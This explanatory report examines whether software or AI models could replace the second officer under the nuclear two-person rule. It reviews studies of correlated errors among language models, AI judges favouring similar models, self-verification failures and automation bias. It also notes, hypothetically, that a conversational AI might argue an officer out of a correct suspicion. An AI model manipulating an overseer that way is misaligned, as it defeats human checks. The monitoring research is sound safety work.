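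The Department of the Air Force does give credit for diversity in one case. Software that supplies navigation data may not need an independent review if the weapon system combines at least two sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and inertial sensors, which track a vehicle's own motion. But the software that combines the sources usually needs the strictest review, because a fault there could undo the benefit of having more than one source.

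The biggest gap for the two-person rule is that these provisions separate the people who write software from the people who examine it, but don't require the software to be independent of the officer who works beside it. A program could pass a strict review and still share the mistakes in that officer's training manual. To close this gap, somebody would have to compare the software's requirements with the officer's training and look for shared assumptions.

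### How the reactor regulator plans for shared defects

Nuclear power plants have a similar problem with the protection systems that shut down a reactor or start emergency cooling when sensors detect danger. Each system has several redundant channels so that one broken part cannot disable it, but if every channel runs the same software, a single design defect can disable them all.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy on common failures in 1993. According to an NRC presentation, applicants had to assess whether their design had enough diversity and layers of defense, and to analyze each "postulated" common failure for each event in the plant's safety analysis. A postulated failure is one that analysts assume happens, even if nobody has found a defect that would cause it. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that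 function.

The policy also called for displays and controls that let operators start critical safety functions by hand, independently of the safety computers. The staff had proposed detailed requirements, such as that equipment "shall be hardwired", but the Commission accepted these only as general guidance to apply case by case, according to a later NRC paper. The policy used people and simpler equipment to back up software, whereas an automated partner would remove a person.

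The NRC has since become more flexible. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to accept risk-informed approaches, which use estimates of how likely and how serious a failure would be to decide how much protection a plant needs. These approaches could allow a plant to have no diverse automatic backup. The Commission approved the change with edits in a decision released on May 25, 2023 (NRC, *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development*, 2023). The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives reviewers current guidance on failures caused by hidden design defects.

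The NRC, like the Air Force, requires independent verification of safety-critical software. Its common-cause policy also addresses what would happen if a shared defect got through anyway, which the Air Force's verification rules do not address directly. This approach is useful for a two-person team because it does not depend on predicting the defect. Analysts could assume that the officer and the software both accept the same wrong act, then work out whether anything else would stop it.

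The newer, risk-informed version would be harder to apply because it needs an estimate of how often the officer and the software would fail together, and nobody has a reliable one. A launch center also lacks the fairly clear safe response that a reactor has and the Gothenburg railway signals had.

### How often different AI models make the same mistake

The Air Force's review rules suit software that people can read line by line, which nobody can do with a learned model. Researchers can instead give two models the same questions and count how often both get the same question wrong.

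*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the second with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the first, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at random.

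Two models from the same company matched only modestly more often than two from different companies. The difference was about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and some other characteristics. Accuracy mattered much more on the smaller leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. The same increase in accuracy added about 5 points on the larger leaderboard.

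Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both missed, so a buyer who chose them for diversity would have gained almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct relationship between the two.

Their measure does not apply directly to checkers that can only accept or refuse, because any two such checkers that are both wrong about an act have given the same answer. The relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong about the same act.

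Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that can handle this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two checkers each judge 90 percent of acts correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of acts and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 percent of acts rather than 1 percent. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model tends to give and how confident it is.

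The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge tended to score models higher when their mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After they accounted for the models' accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. The study shows that similarity and leniency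 are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

### One developer or several

If models shared errors only with others from the same developer, the Air Force could avoid the problem by buying from two companies. Several 2026 studies bear on whether that would work.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi* (2026) covers rough estimates of quantities, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares the problems models found when reviewing the same work.

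| Study | What it measured | Same source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.36 (one family) | 0.26 (different families) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.40 (Google's Gemini models) | 0.42 (different companies) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi* | Correlation of errors | 0.91 (one model) | 0.59 (different models) |
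| *When Does a Second Model Help?* | Share of findings in common | 52–62% (one model) | 37–46% (different models) |

Using two different models is clearly better than using one model twice. Choosing models from different developers helps less dependably. In the estimation study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. The review study measured overlap in what the models found, which may differ from the overlap in what they missed.

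The most capable models that Hossain and colleagues tested tended to err together, even though they came from three different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time on the main test, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, higher than among the Gemini models.

The correlation between these leading models and small, openly available ones was only 0.07. The small models were wrong about a third of the time. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that when one leading model errs, a leading model from another company also errs a little under half the time, and a small model errs about four times in ten. The small model would therefore catch slightly more of the leading model's mistakes, but it would also object to many more correct decisions.

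Gorbett and colleagues came closer to the nuclear problem because they counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed this rate. With one way of reading the models' activity, the rate was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a model's family was a poor guide to how well a particular pair would perform.

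This does not mean that correlation would be unimportant for a nuclear checker. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of wrong acts and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The models in the study made many errors, so *p*² was fairly large and about half of the joint mistakes were due to chance. If each checker missed only one act in 1,000, chance would produce one joint miss in a million acts. With a correlation of 0.36, both would miss about 3.6 acts in 10,000. Using different families, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 2.6. That would prevent more than a quarter of the joint misses, but the rate would still be about 260 times the rate for independent checkers. These figures assume that the correlations would be the same for much more reliable checkers, which nobody has tested.

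A few pairs seem nearly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. Sixty-two tasks are too few to settle much, and other studies have found higher correlations between models from different companies. Still, the result suggests that buyers should measure how strongly the errors of their chosen pair correlate on the task they have in mind.

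The developer matters more when one model checks another's work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

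*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports the same tendency for questions about medical images. All six models tested were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even though the researchers hid which model had written each one. If an AI model wrote part of a nuclear program, a review by the same model would therefore be a poor independent check.

### People and models compared

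A launch center must choose between a second person and a machine, so it matters whether people share errors less than models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Kohli calculated that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Across three sets of questions, the equivalent figure for human annotators was between four and six.

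That comparison favors people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, even if most of them had made the same mistake. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The study cites earlier findings of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though on different questions.

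These results are a reason not to replace both officers with AI models from different companies and call them independent. They are much weaker evidence against replacing one officer, because the remaining human and the model might still make different mistakes. The human annotators and forecasters also worked separately, while launch officers train together, share a room and may hear each other's answers.

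### What question-answering tests can show about a nuclear checker

Nearly all these studies used general questions in ordinary language, and the models made many mistakes on them. A program that compares two codes has no training data and nothing to interpret. Any errors it shares with another checker would probably come from a wrong requirement, a faulty tool or a false input, and no study of language models can estimate how often those occur.

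The studies are more relevant to a learned model that watches a technician or judges whether a message makes sense. They are good evidence that a different developer, design or brand does not guarantee independent errors, but they cannot be used to estimate the failure rate for a particular room, set of tools and maintenance procedure. Lu and colleagues found that models gained more from checking logic and mathematics than from checking facts, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

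A correlation also does not show why two models share an error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both erred in the same places. Possible causes included similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them. Each would need a different remedy; new training data, for example, would not help if the instructions were unclear.

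A wrong answer key can make two models look as if they share an error when both were right. In the estimation study, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possibly having wrong answers, but removing those items changed the results little. A test of checkers for nuclear work would need the same kind of audit, preferably by people who did not write the procedure under test.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. Testers give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. Testers could do the same with nuclear checkers by asking whether one step must come before another, and then whether it must come after.

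The check misses consistent errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look like correct agreement. A mistake in a shared manual would probably have this effect, because everyone who followed it would consistently give the same wrong answer.

The biggest gap in this research is that most of it compares models with other models. The Air Force would need to know how often a particular program misses the same wrong acts that Air Force officers miss. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like those of people. If the same is true of models that watch technicians, improving them could also make them more likely to miss what a human partner misses. To find out, testers would have to show officers and software the same staged wrong acts and record which ones both miss.

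## How one officer behaves beside a machine

Replacing the second person with software could change how the remaining officer works, because people who expect a machine to catch mistakes may look less carefully themselves. If that happens, testing officers and software separately on the same staged acts won't reveal which acts both would miss when working together. Testers can measure this change only by testing the officer and the software together.

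Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says it can persist "even in the face of contradictory information". Complacency is a closely related problem, in which a person who trusts a machine stops watching it carefully. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that can follow. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite contrary evidence.

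A technician who missed a wrong part because the monitoring software gave no alert would make an omission error, while an officer who accepted a false message because a screen labeled it genuine would make a commission error.

### What an automated aid does to attention

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of error in simulated cockpits. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watch a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

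Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 routine events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance, but students who had it missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. If the aid had not affected students' attention, the aid and the student would both have missed about 0.18 of every 100 events. They both missed 2.44, nearly 14 times as many.

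This correlated failure differs from those caused by shared manuals or hard cases. Both groups faced the same six events, so the events cannot explain the difference. The students' misses coincided with the aid's because the students had come to rely on it. An officer and a program could likewise fail independently in separate tests, then fail together once the officer relies on the program.

The students also followed the aid's wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23 percent of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. A warning that software is fallible may therefore do little to keep an officer alert.

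The participants were students doing a demanding task for course credit, and a launch officer has more training and much more at stake. The aid also gave people instructions, whereas an automated partner might only block a step after an officer had chosen it. That design should cause fewer commission errors because the officer has no instruction to follow, but it could still cause omission errors if the officer assumed that the program would block any mistake.

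Military crews have also had trouble overseeing automated systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes how the US Army's Patriot air defense systems shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. People were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the automated system they were operating. Depp and Scharre consider it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake and take over.

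People do sometimes overrule a machine. Depp and Scharre give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer whose warning computers reported an American missile attack in 1983. He suspected a malfunction because the attack seemed oddly small and ground radars had not detected it, and he correctly reported a false alarm. An officer who saw only the program's verdict would lack Petrov's second source of evidence and his reason to doubt the first.

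### Whether a second person catches the machine's mistakes

One argument for keeping two officers is that the second can catch a machine's mistakes when the first trusts it too much. Skitka tested this idea with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same kind of task, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Both members of each pair were responsible for watching the displays, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to solve, to represent a co-pilot's other duties.

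Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), describes pairs and individuals as equally prone to both kinds of error.

If two people each independently missed an average of 1.85 events in six, or 31 percent, both would miss the same event less than 10 percent of the time, or about 0.6 times in six. The pairs missed far more than that. A smaller benefit could have gone undetected, though, and a co-pilot busy with arithmetic is less help than someone whose only task is to watch.

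One possible explanation is social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watched a screen to spot brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An automated aid might make this worse, because each person could leave the watching to the other person or to the machine.

The researchers also tried three remedies. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it reduced the number of wrong instructions that participants followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But it did not reduce omission errors, in which participants failed to notice something the aid had left out.

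The results weaken the case for a second person as a safeguard against faulty software. They also weaken the case for adding software to an existing team, because two people and a machine may not provide three independent checks. In Skitka's first experiment, individuals without an aid missed far fewer critical events than participants in the second experiment, who all had an aid. The experiments differed in length and training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

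Automation bias affects professional pilots as well as students. A parallel NASA study found it in two-person professional crews, although the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

The aids in these experiments did little more than announce events. A current AI system could explain its reasoning, which might help an officer spot a mistake or might make a wrong answer more convincing. It would probably also be right more often, so the officer would get less practice at catching its errors.

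### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Civil aviation has a closer parallel to replacing a launch officer with software. Airbus and Dassault Aviation asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. Two pilots would still handle takeoff and landing. According to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* (2023), the proposal barred pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. EASA was then considering allowing such flights as early as 2027.

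EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and emergencies. The basic plan was for one pilot to leave the flight deck for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

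The researchers found no adequate substitute for several things the second pilot does, including noticing that a colleague has become incapacitated. A co-pilot can see sweating, a change in skin color or a strange control input, and can ask whether the other pilot is all right. In a 1971 simulation, co-pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but would often notice the problem later than a co-pilot.

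Complete medical incapacitation is rare, although the project's reports differ on how rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives 0.45 per ten million and cites the same source. Subtle incapacitation seems much more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, but the survey did not define the term, and many answers probably included severe tiredness.

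American accident records from the 1980s illustrate what a second pilot can do. On charter and similar flights, investigators recorded 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed the aircraft safely after all 51 recorded incapacitations. The two groups flew different aircraft under different rules, and accident records may leave out charter pilots who fell ill but landed safely. Even so, the contrast is hard to explain without the second pilot.

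Fatigue is another hazard. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and pilots reported boredom throughout. Waking the resting pilot would not immediately solve the problem, because grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The experiment did not detect this effect in crews' performance, but it had few participants.

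The solo pilot also has no colleague to cross-check their work. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expect that software could check some predictable tasks, but that current technology could not check every task and decision. Pilots would have to check the rest themselves, and a person who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again when reviewing it.

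The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that solo cruising is as safe as flying with two pilots. This does not prove that it is less safe. The manufacturers told them that the aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but gave no details of how this would work or what it could detect. EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. It now plans to focus on advanced cockpit technology that supports two pilots, and would consider new ways of operating only after experience with two-pilot crews had shown that the technology improved safety.

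Airbus had argued that new technology would help crews divide their time in the cockpit better, and The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* quotes the company as saying that pilots could better balance work and rest on long flights. Its design goals also include managing drowsiness, reducing workload and limiting errors, which were among the researchers' concerns. But the researchers could not judge whether Airbus's designs would meet these goals without knowing how the designs worked.

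The proposal is still contentious. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, published in December 2026, transport unions accused manufacturers and airlines of trying to cut costs at passengers' expense. A working paper submitted to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, argued that automation should support two pilots because it cannot replace one of them. Because unions want to protect jobs and airlines want to save on wages, the simulator results are better evidence than either side's statements.

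Regulators allow single-pilot flights in some small aircraft, partly because an accident would kill fewer people. That reasoning counts against a lone officer with a nuclear weapon, since an accident or unauthorized use could kill far more people than an airliner crash. Regulators can also withdraw permission, even for small jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that the US regulator had ended a 40-year-old exemption affecting about 1,250 business jets.

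### How a flight differs from a nuclear task

An airliner needs continuous control, so a pilot's collapse can quickly endanger everyone aboard. A launch officer's collapse could leave the Air Force unable to launch its missiles, but it would not cause an unauthorized launch. A technician who fell ill during maintenance could leave a weapon vulnerable, though the work would usually stop. Detecting incapacitation, one of the main obstacles to letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, is therefore less important for preventing the misuse of nuclear weapons.

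The aviation proposal is also less drastic in that the resting pilot stays on the aircraft and can return to help, even if that takes time. If software replaced the second officer in a launch center, the remaining officer might have nobody else nearby to call on.

Automated checks that can block an action also suit much nuclear maintenance better than they suit flying. Blocking a maintenance step can usually make a weapon safer, because the technicians can stop and ask for help. A pilot cannot stop an aircraft in midair, and a machine that overrides a correct command may cause a crash.

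Airlines need a second pilot mainly to share the work, catch mistakes and take over in an emergency. The most important difference is that the two-person rule must also stop an authorized person who intends to do harm. When Rutten, Zon and Roelen assessed security threats to a solo flight, they considered bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but not a deliberate act by the pilot. Their results are therefore useful evidence about error and fatigue, but little evidence about how well a machine would protect against an insider. EASA lists "a solution to prevent security threats" among the requirements for a future cockpit but does not specify one.

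### The Germanwings crash

A co-pilot deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 into a mountainside in the French Alps on March 24, 2015, killing all 150 people on board. According to the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, he waited until he was alone in the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend. He kept the door locked and ignored calls from air traffic controllers, requests to enter and knocks on the door.

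The Germanwings flight had a second qualified pilot aboard, but he was locked out of the cockpit. Manufacturers had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers out, and the stronger door also kept the crew from reaching the pilot who was crashing the aircraft. An automated nuclear safeguard could create a similar problem if, in keeping outsiders away from a weapon, it also kept colleagues from stopping an insider.

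Medical screening had failed as well. A psychiatrist had prescribed the co-pilot antidepressants and sleeping medication in the weeks before the crash, but no one told the authorities about his mental state. BEA found that the certification process, which relied on pilots to report a decline in their health between examinations, had not prevented him from flying. Nuclear units screen their members more closely, but their reliability program also depends on someone learning of a problem and reporting it. A partner offers some protection if no one does.

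After the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, and many European airlines did so. When one pilot left, a flight attendant usually took the empty place. Euronews (2016) noted that the BEA recommended neither this practice nor a change to the door rules in its final report. The BEA argued that no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. EASA relaxed its recommendation in 2016 to let airlines decide after assessing their own risks, and Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, dropped the practice the following year.

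A flight attendant would not qualify as a partner under the US Air Force's two-person rule, because few attendants could recognize an incorrect autopilot setting. An attendant could still notice that a pilot had locked out a colleague, call for help and perhaps open the door. The cockpit rule therefore provided a witness who might be able to intervene, but not someone as competent as the pilot to check the pilot's actions.

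Software might have done better at recognizing the act itself. An autopilot could compare the selected altitude with a map of the terrain and block a descent into a mountain. This comparison is exact and does not depend on why the pilot chose the altitude. But it would not protect against a pilot who switched the autopilot off, unless designers gave the machine final authority over the aircraft and accepted the risk that a fault could make it override a pilot who was trying to save the aircraft.

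### Whether a machine can deter

A person may decide against misconduct because a colleague would see it. The Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone in the cockpit to crash the plane, and he had been alone when he practiced the autopilot settings on the previous flight, which suggests that the other pilot's presence mattered to him. He may have feared being stopped more than being seen, however, and a single case cannot show how often a partner's presence prevents such an act altogether.

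A person who knows that software is recording every step may expect the authorities to find out about an unauthorized act. That should help deter someone who fears losing a career or going to prison, but it would not deter someone who expects to die in the attempt or believes that punishment no longer matters. To stop such a person, the machine would need to block the act or summon someone who could.

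Software might also detect warning signs before the act that a human partner would miss. The co-pilot rehearsed while he was alone in the cockpit, so no colleague there could have noticed. A program monitoring autopilot settings could have reported a strange selection immediately, if its designers had thought to look for one and somebody on the ground had been ready to respond. In a nuclear unit, a similar program could report small irregularities that a partner might dismiss as harmless.

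### Whether an officer can argue with it

In most accounts, the captain of B-59 gave up the idea of using the nuclear torpedo after talking to other officers. A program that compares codes cannot calm a frightened officer or ask what made them suspicious. It can refuse a step, but an officer under pressure may mistake an unexplained refusal for a malfunction and look for a way to continue instead of reconsidering. The experiments on dissent used human dissenters, so they do not show whether a machine's refusal would give an officer the same confidence to disobey.

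A program that ignores arguments also has an advantage, because a persuasive or senior officer cannot talk it into accepting the wrong code. A conversational AI system could discuss the reasons for a refusal, but the officer might then convince it to approve a wrong act, or it might convince the officer that a correct suspicion was mistaken.

If an officer sees the program's answer before examining the evidence, the check resembles the primed double checks that nurses performed in hospitals. Designers could instead withhold the program's answer until the officer has recorded a decision. This would protect the officer's first judgment from automation bias, but it would slow the work and could not stop an officer from becoming careless after months of agreeing with the program.

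### Who takes the blame

When two officers turn their keys, both have to answer for it. If a machine replaces one of them, the remaining officer might feel more responsible, as the only person present, or less responsible, because the software had approved the act. Skitka's first experiment suggests that feeling less responsible is a danger. Students who felt they could shift responsibility for the task to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

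Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots in a simulator feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation, however, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. A rule that names the remaining officer as solely responsible might therefore change who gets punished without making the officer more careful.

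The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A lone officer could make the same mistake when telling investigators what happened. Software would at least keep a record that did not depend on memory, although only of what its designers had chosen to capture.

### What a machine does better

A program does not tire, defer to rank or form friendships, so it would not keep quiet to protect a colleague. At Malmstrom, dozens of missile officers knew about the cheating and did not report it. A sensor could have reported the blast doors that crews left open while an officer napped, regardless of the effect on anyone's career. But loyalty and fear could still influence the people who set the alarm, read its reports or have the authority to switch it off.

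A tireless machine does not keep the person beside it attentive, however. Launch officers already work 24-hour alerts, and a lone officer would have no colleague to talk to. Railways use devices that drivers must respond to at intervals, and the EASA study considered something similar for solo pilots. Such a device in a launch center could show that the officer was awake, but not that the officer was still examining each message instead of waiting for the software to approve it.

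## What a substitute would have to show

A device that keeps a lone officer awake would replace only a small part of what a partner does. A substitute for the whole partner should meet three conditions:

1. It performs every function that the partner performed.
2. It performs each function at least as well.
3. It does not add a failure worse than the ones it prevents.

The first condition rules out trading one function for another. A program that never misread a code would still fail that condition if it could not report a colleague's misconduct. The condition about new failures matters because software can fail in ways that a person cannot. A faulty update could weaken every launch center on the same day, whereas an officer who falls asleep weakens one center for part of a shift.

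Nobody has published an error rate for nuclear teams, so showing that software works "at least as well" as a second person requires a direct comparison. Testers would have to stage the same wrong acts for two-person teams and for officers working with software. Suppose both kinds of team miss 5 percent of the acts. Testers would need about 1,500 staged acts for each kind of team to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the software teams' miss rate is no more than two percentage points higher.

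### The standard the Air Force already applies

US practice has long included a test of equivalence. The U.S. Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) allowed developers to request an exception for an innovative design that broke a specific rule but appeared to meet the Pentagon's safety standards. They had to supply an engineering analysis showing that the design "meets or exceeds the intent" of the criteria. Supporters of a software partner could have argued that the two-operator rule is meant to stop one person from launching a missile, and that software can do this by withholding permission.

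The Air Force has since replaced that instruction. In March 2020 the U.S. Air Force set out three kinds of exception, which it calls deviations:

- A technical deviation departs from a requirement but "essentially affords the same level" of surety. It can last indefinitely and needs no extra safeguards.
- A temporary deviation lasts up to 12 months and needs extra safeguards in the meantime.
- A permanent deviation leaves a vulnerability that the Air Force cannot feasibly or affordably correct. It needs extra safeguards too, and the responsible command reviews it every year.

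An equivalent partner would need only a technical deviation. But two deviations that are harmless separately can create a vulnerability together, so the Air Force also examines their combined effect.

Developers who replace a required safety feature with another measure must calculate the resulting risk and show that the total is no worse than "high", the fourth of seven levels that end at "existential". This test is looser than the three conditions above, because strength in one function can make up for weakness in another. Supporters of software could reasonably argue that total risk is what matters, and that an officer who compares codes badly but deters misconduct is not obviously better than a program with the opposite qualities.

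The calculation needs an estimate of how often officers will deliberately try to misuse a weapon, which is hard to make. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) refers to numerical standards for unauthorized launch, but it omits the numbers and tells developers to contact the safety staff. Even those numbers would be targets, not evidence of how people behave. Without such evidence, a single total could hide the complete loss of one function, but comparing each function separately would reveal it.

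### Who would judge the case

The program manager would first prepare a safety evaluation, and a separate organization would confirm that it was correct and complete. The Air Force Safety Center would then decide whether to certify the design. A senior commander can accept the operational risk of a deviation that the Safety Center does not endorse, but the system may then lose its certification.

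Removing the second officer would require both a certified design and authorization in the weapon system's own safety rules, which a Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group proposes. The Department of Defense's *Safety Studies and Reviews* (1996) describes how such groups worked under a manual that the department replaced in 2014. Members came from the armed services, US Strategic Command, the Department of Energy and a Pentagon agency for special weapons. None could have direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the system under review, and each had to reach an independent judgment. Once the members had signed their report, nobody could change it except to correct administrative errors.

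The group had to examine how units authenticated nuclear orders, so it would have reviewed any software that took over this job. According to the Department of Defense (1996), the study before a system entered service also had to identify every safety criterion that the design did not meet or officials had waived.

But the group had limited power. The service that owned the weapon system convened the group, chose its chair and could reject its findings. Members could also draft rules that let a system keep operating with a known vulnerability. A software partner could therefore have entered service without being fully equivalent to a human one, as long as officials knew of the weakness and accepted it.

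Reviewers also drew on two analyses defined in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996). An unauthorized launch analysis examines how people might deliberately launch or release a weapon before an order to execute a war plan. An inadvertent launch analysis covers accidents, including those caused by human mistakes, broken components or both.

A software partner might do well in an analysis of accidental failure and badly in one of deliberate misuse. Engineers can estimate how often a broken chip would make a program accept the wrong code. For deliberate misuse, analysts would have to consider everyone who could alter, disable or overrule the program. The Air Force term "cognizant agent" can apply to anyone whose normal duties give them the knowledge and opportunity to tamper with critical components or codes, which would include many of the people who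 maintain the software.

The Air Force still requires unauthorized launch studies, but it assigns them to the program manager, with support from the Safety Center. The office that wants the software approved would therefore lead the study of how insiders might misuse it, which makes the outside reviewers more important.

### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon to work whenever the president orders its use and never to work otherwise. Planners call this the always/never problem, and a measure that helps meet one requirement often makes the other harder to meet. A checker violates "never" if it accepts an unauthorized order and "always" if it refuses a valid one.

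The four surety standards cover only what must never happen, so a launch console that refused every order could satisfy them all. The requirement that valid orders always be carried out comes from elsewhere in the policy, which says the Department of Defense wants its forces to carry out the nuclear mission in a "safe, secure, and reliable manner". Neither of the two launch analyses covers valid orders that fail to get through, so a case for a software partner would need a separate study of false refusals.

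In maintenance, a false refusal usually only delays the work, but if false refusals are frequent, technicians can learn to assume that any refusal is a software fault and ignore it. Suppose technicians perform 10,000 correct steps for every wrong one. Software that catches nearly every wrong step but also refuses one correct step in 1,000 will produce about ten false refusals for each correct one.

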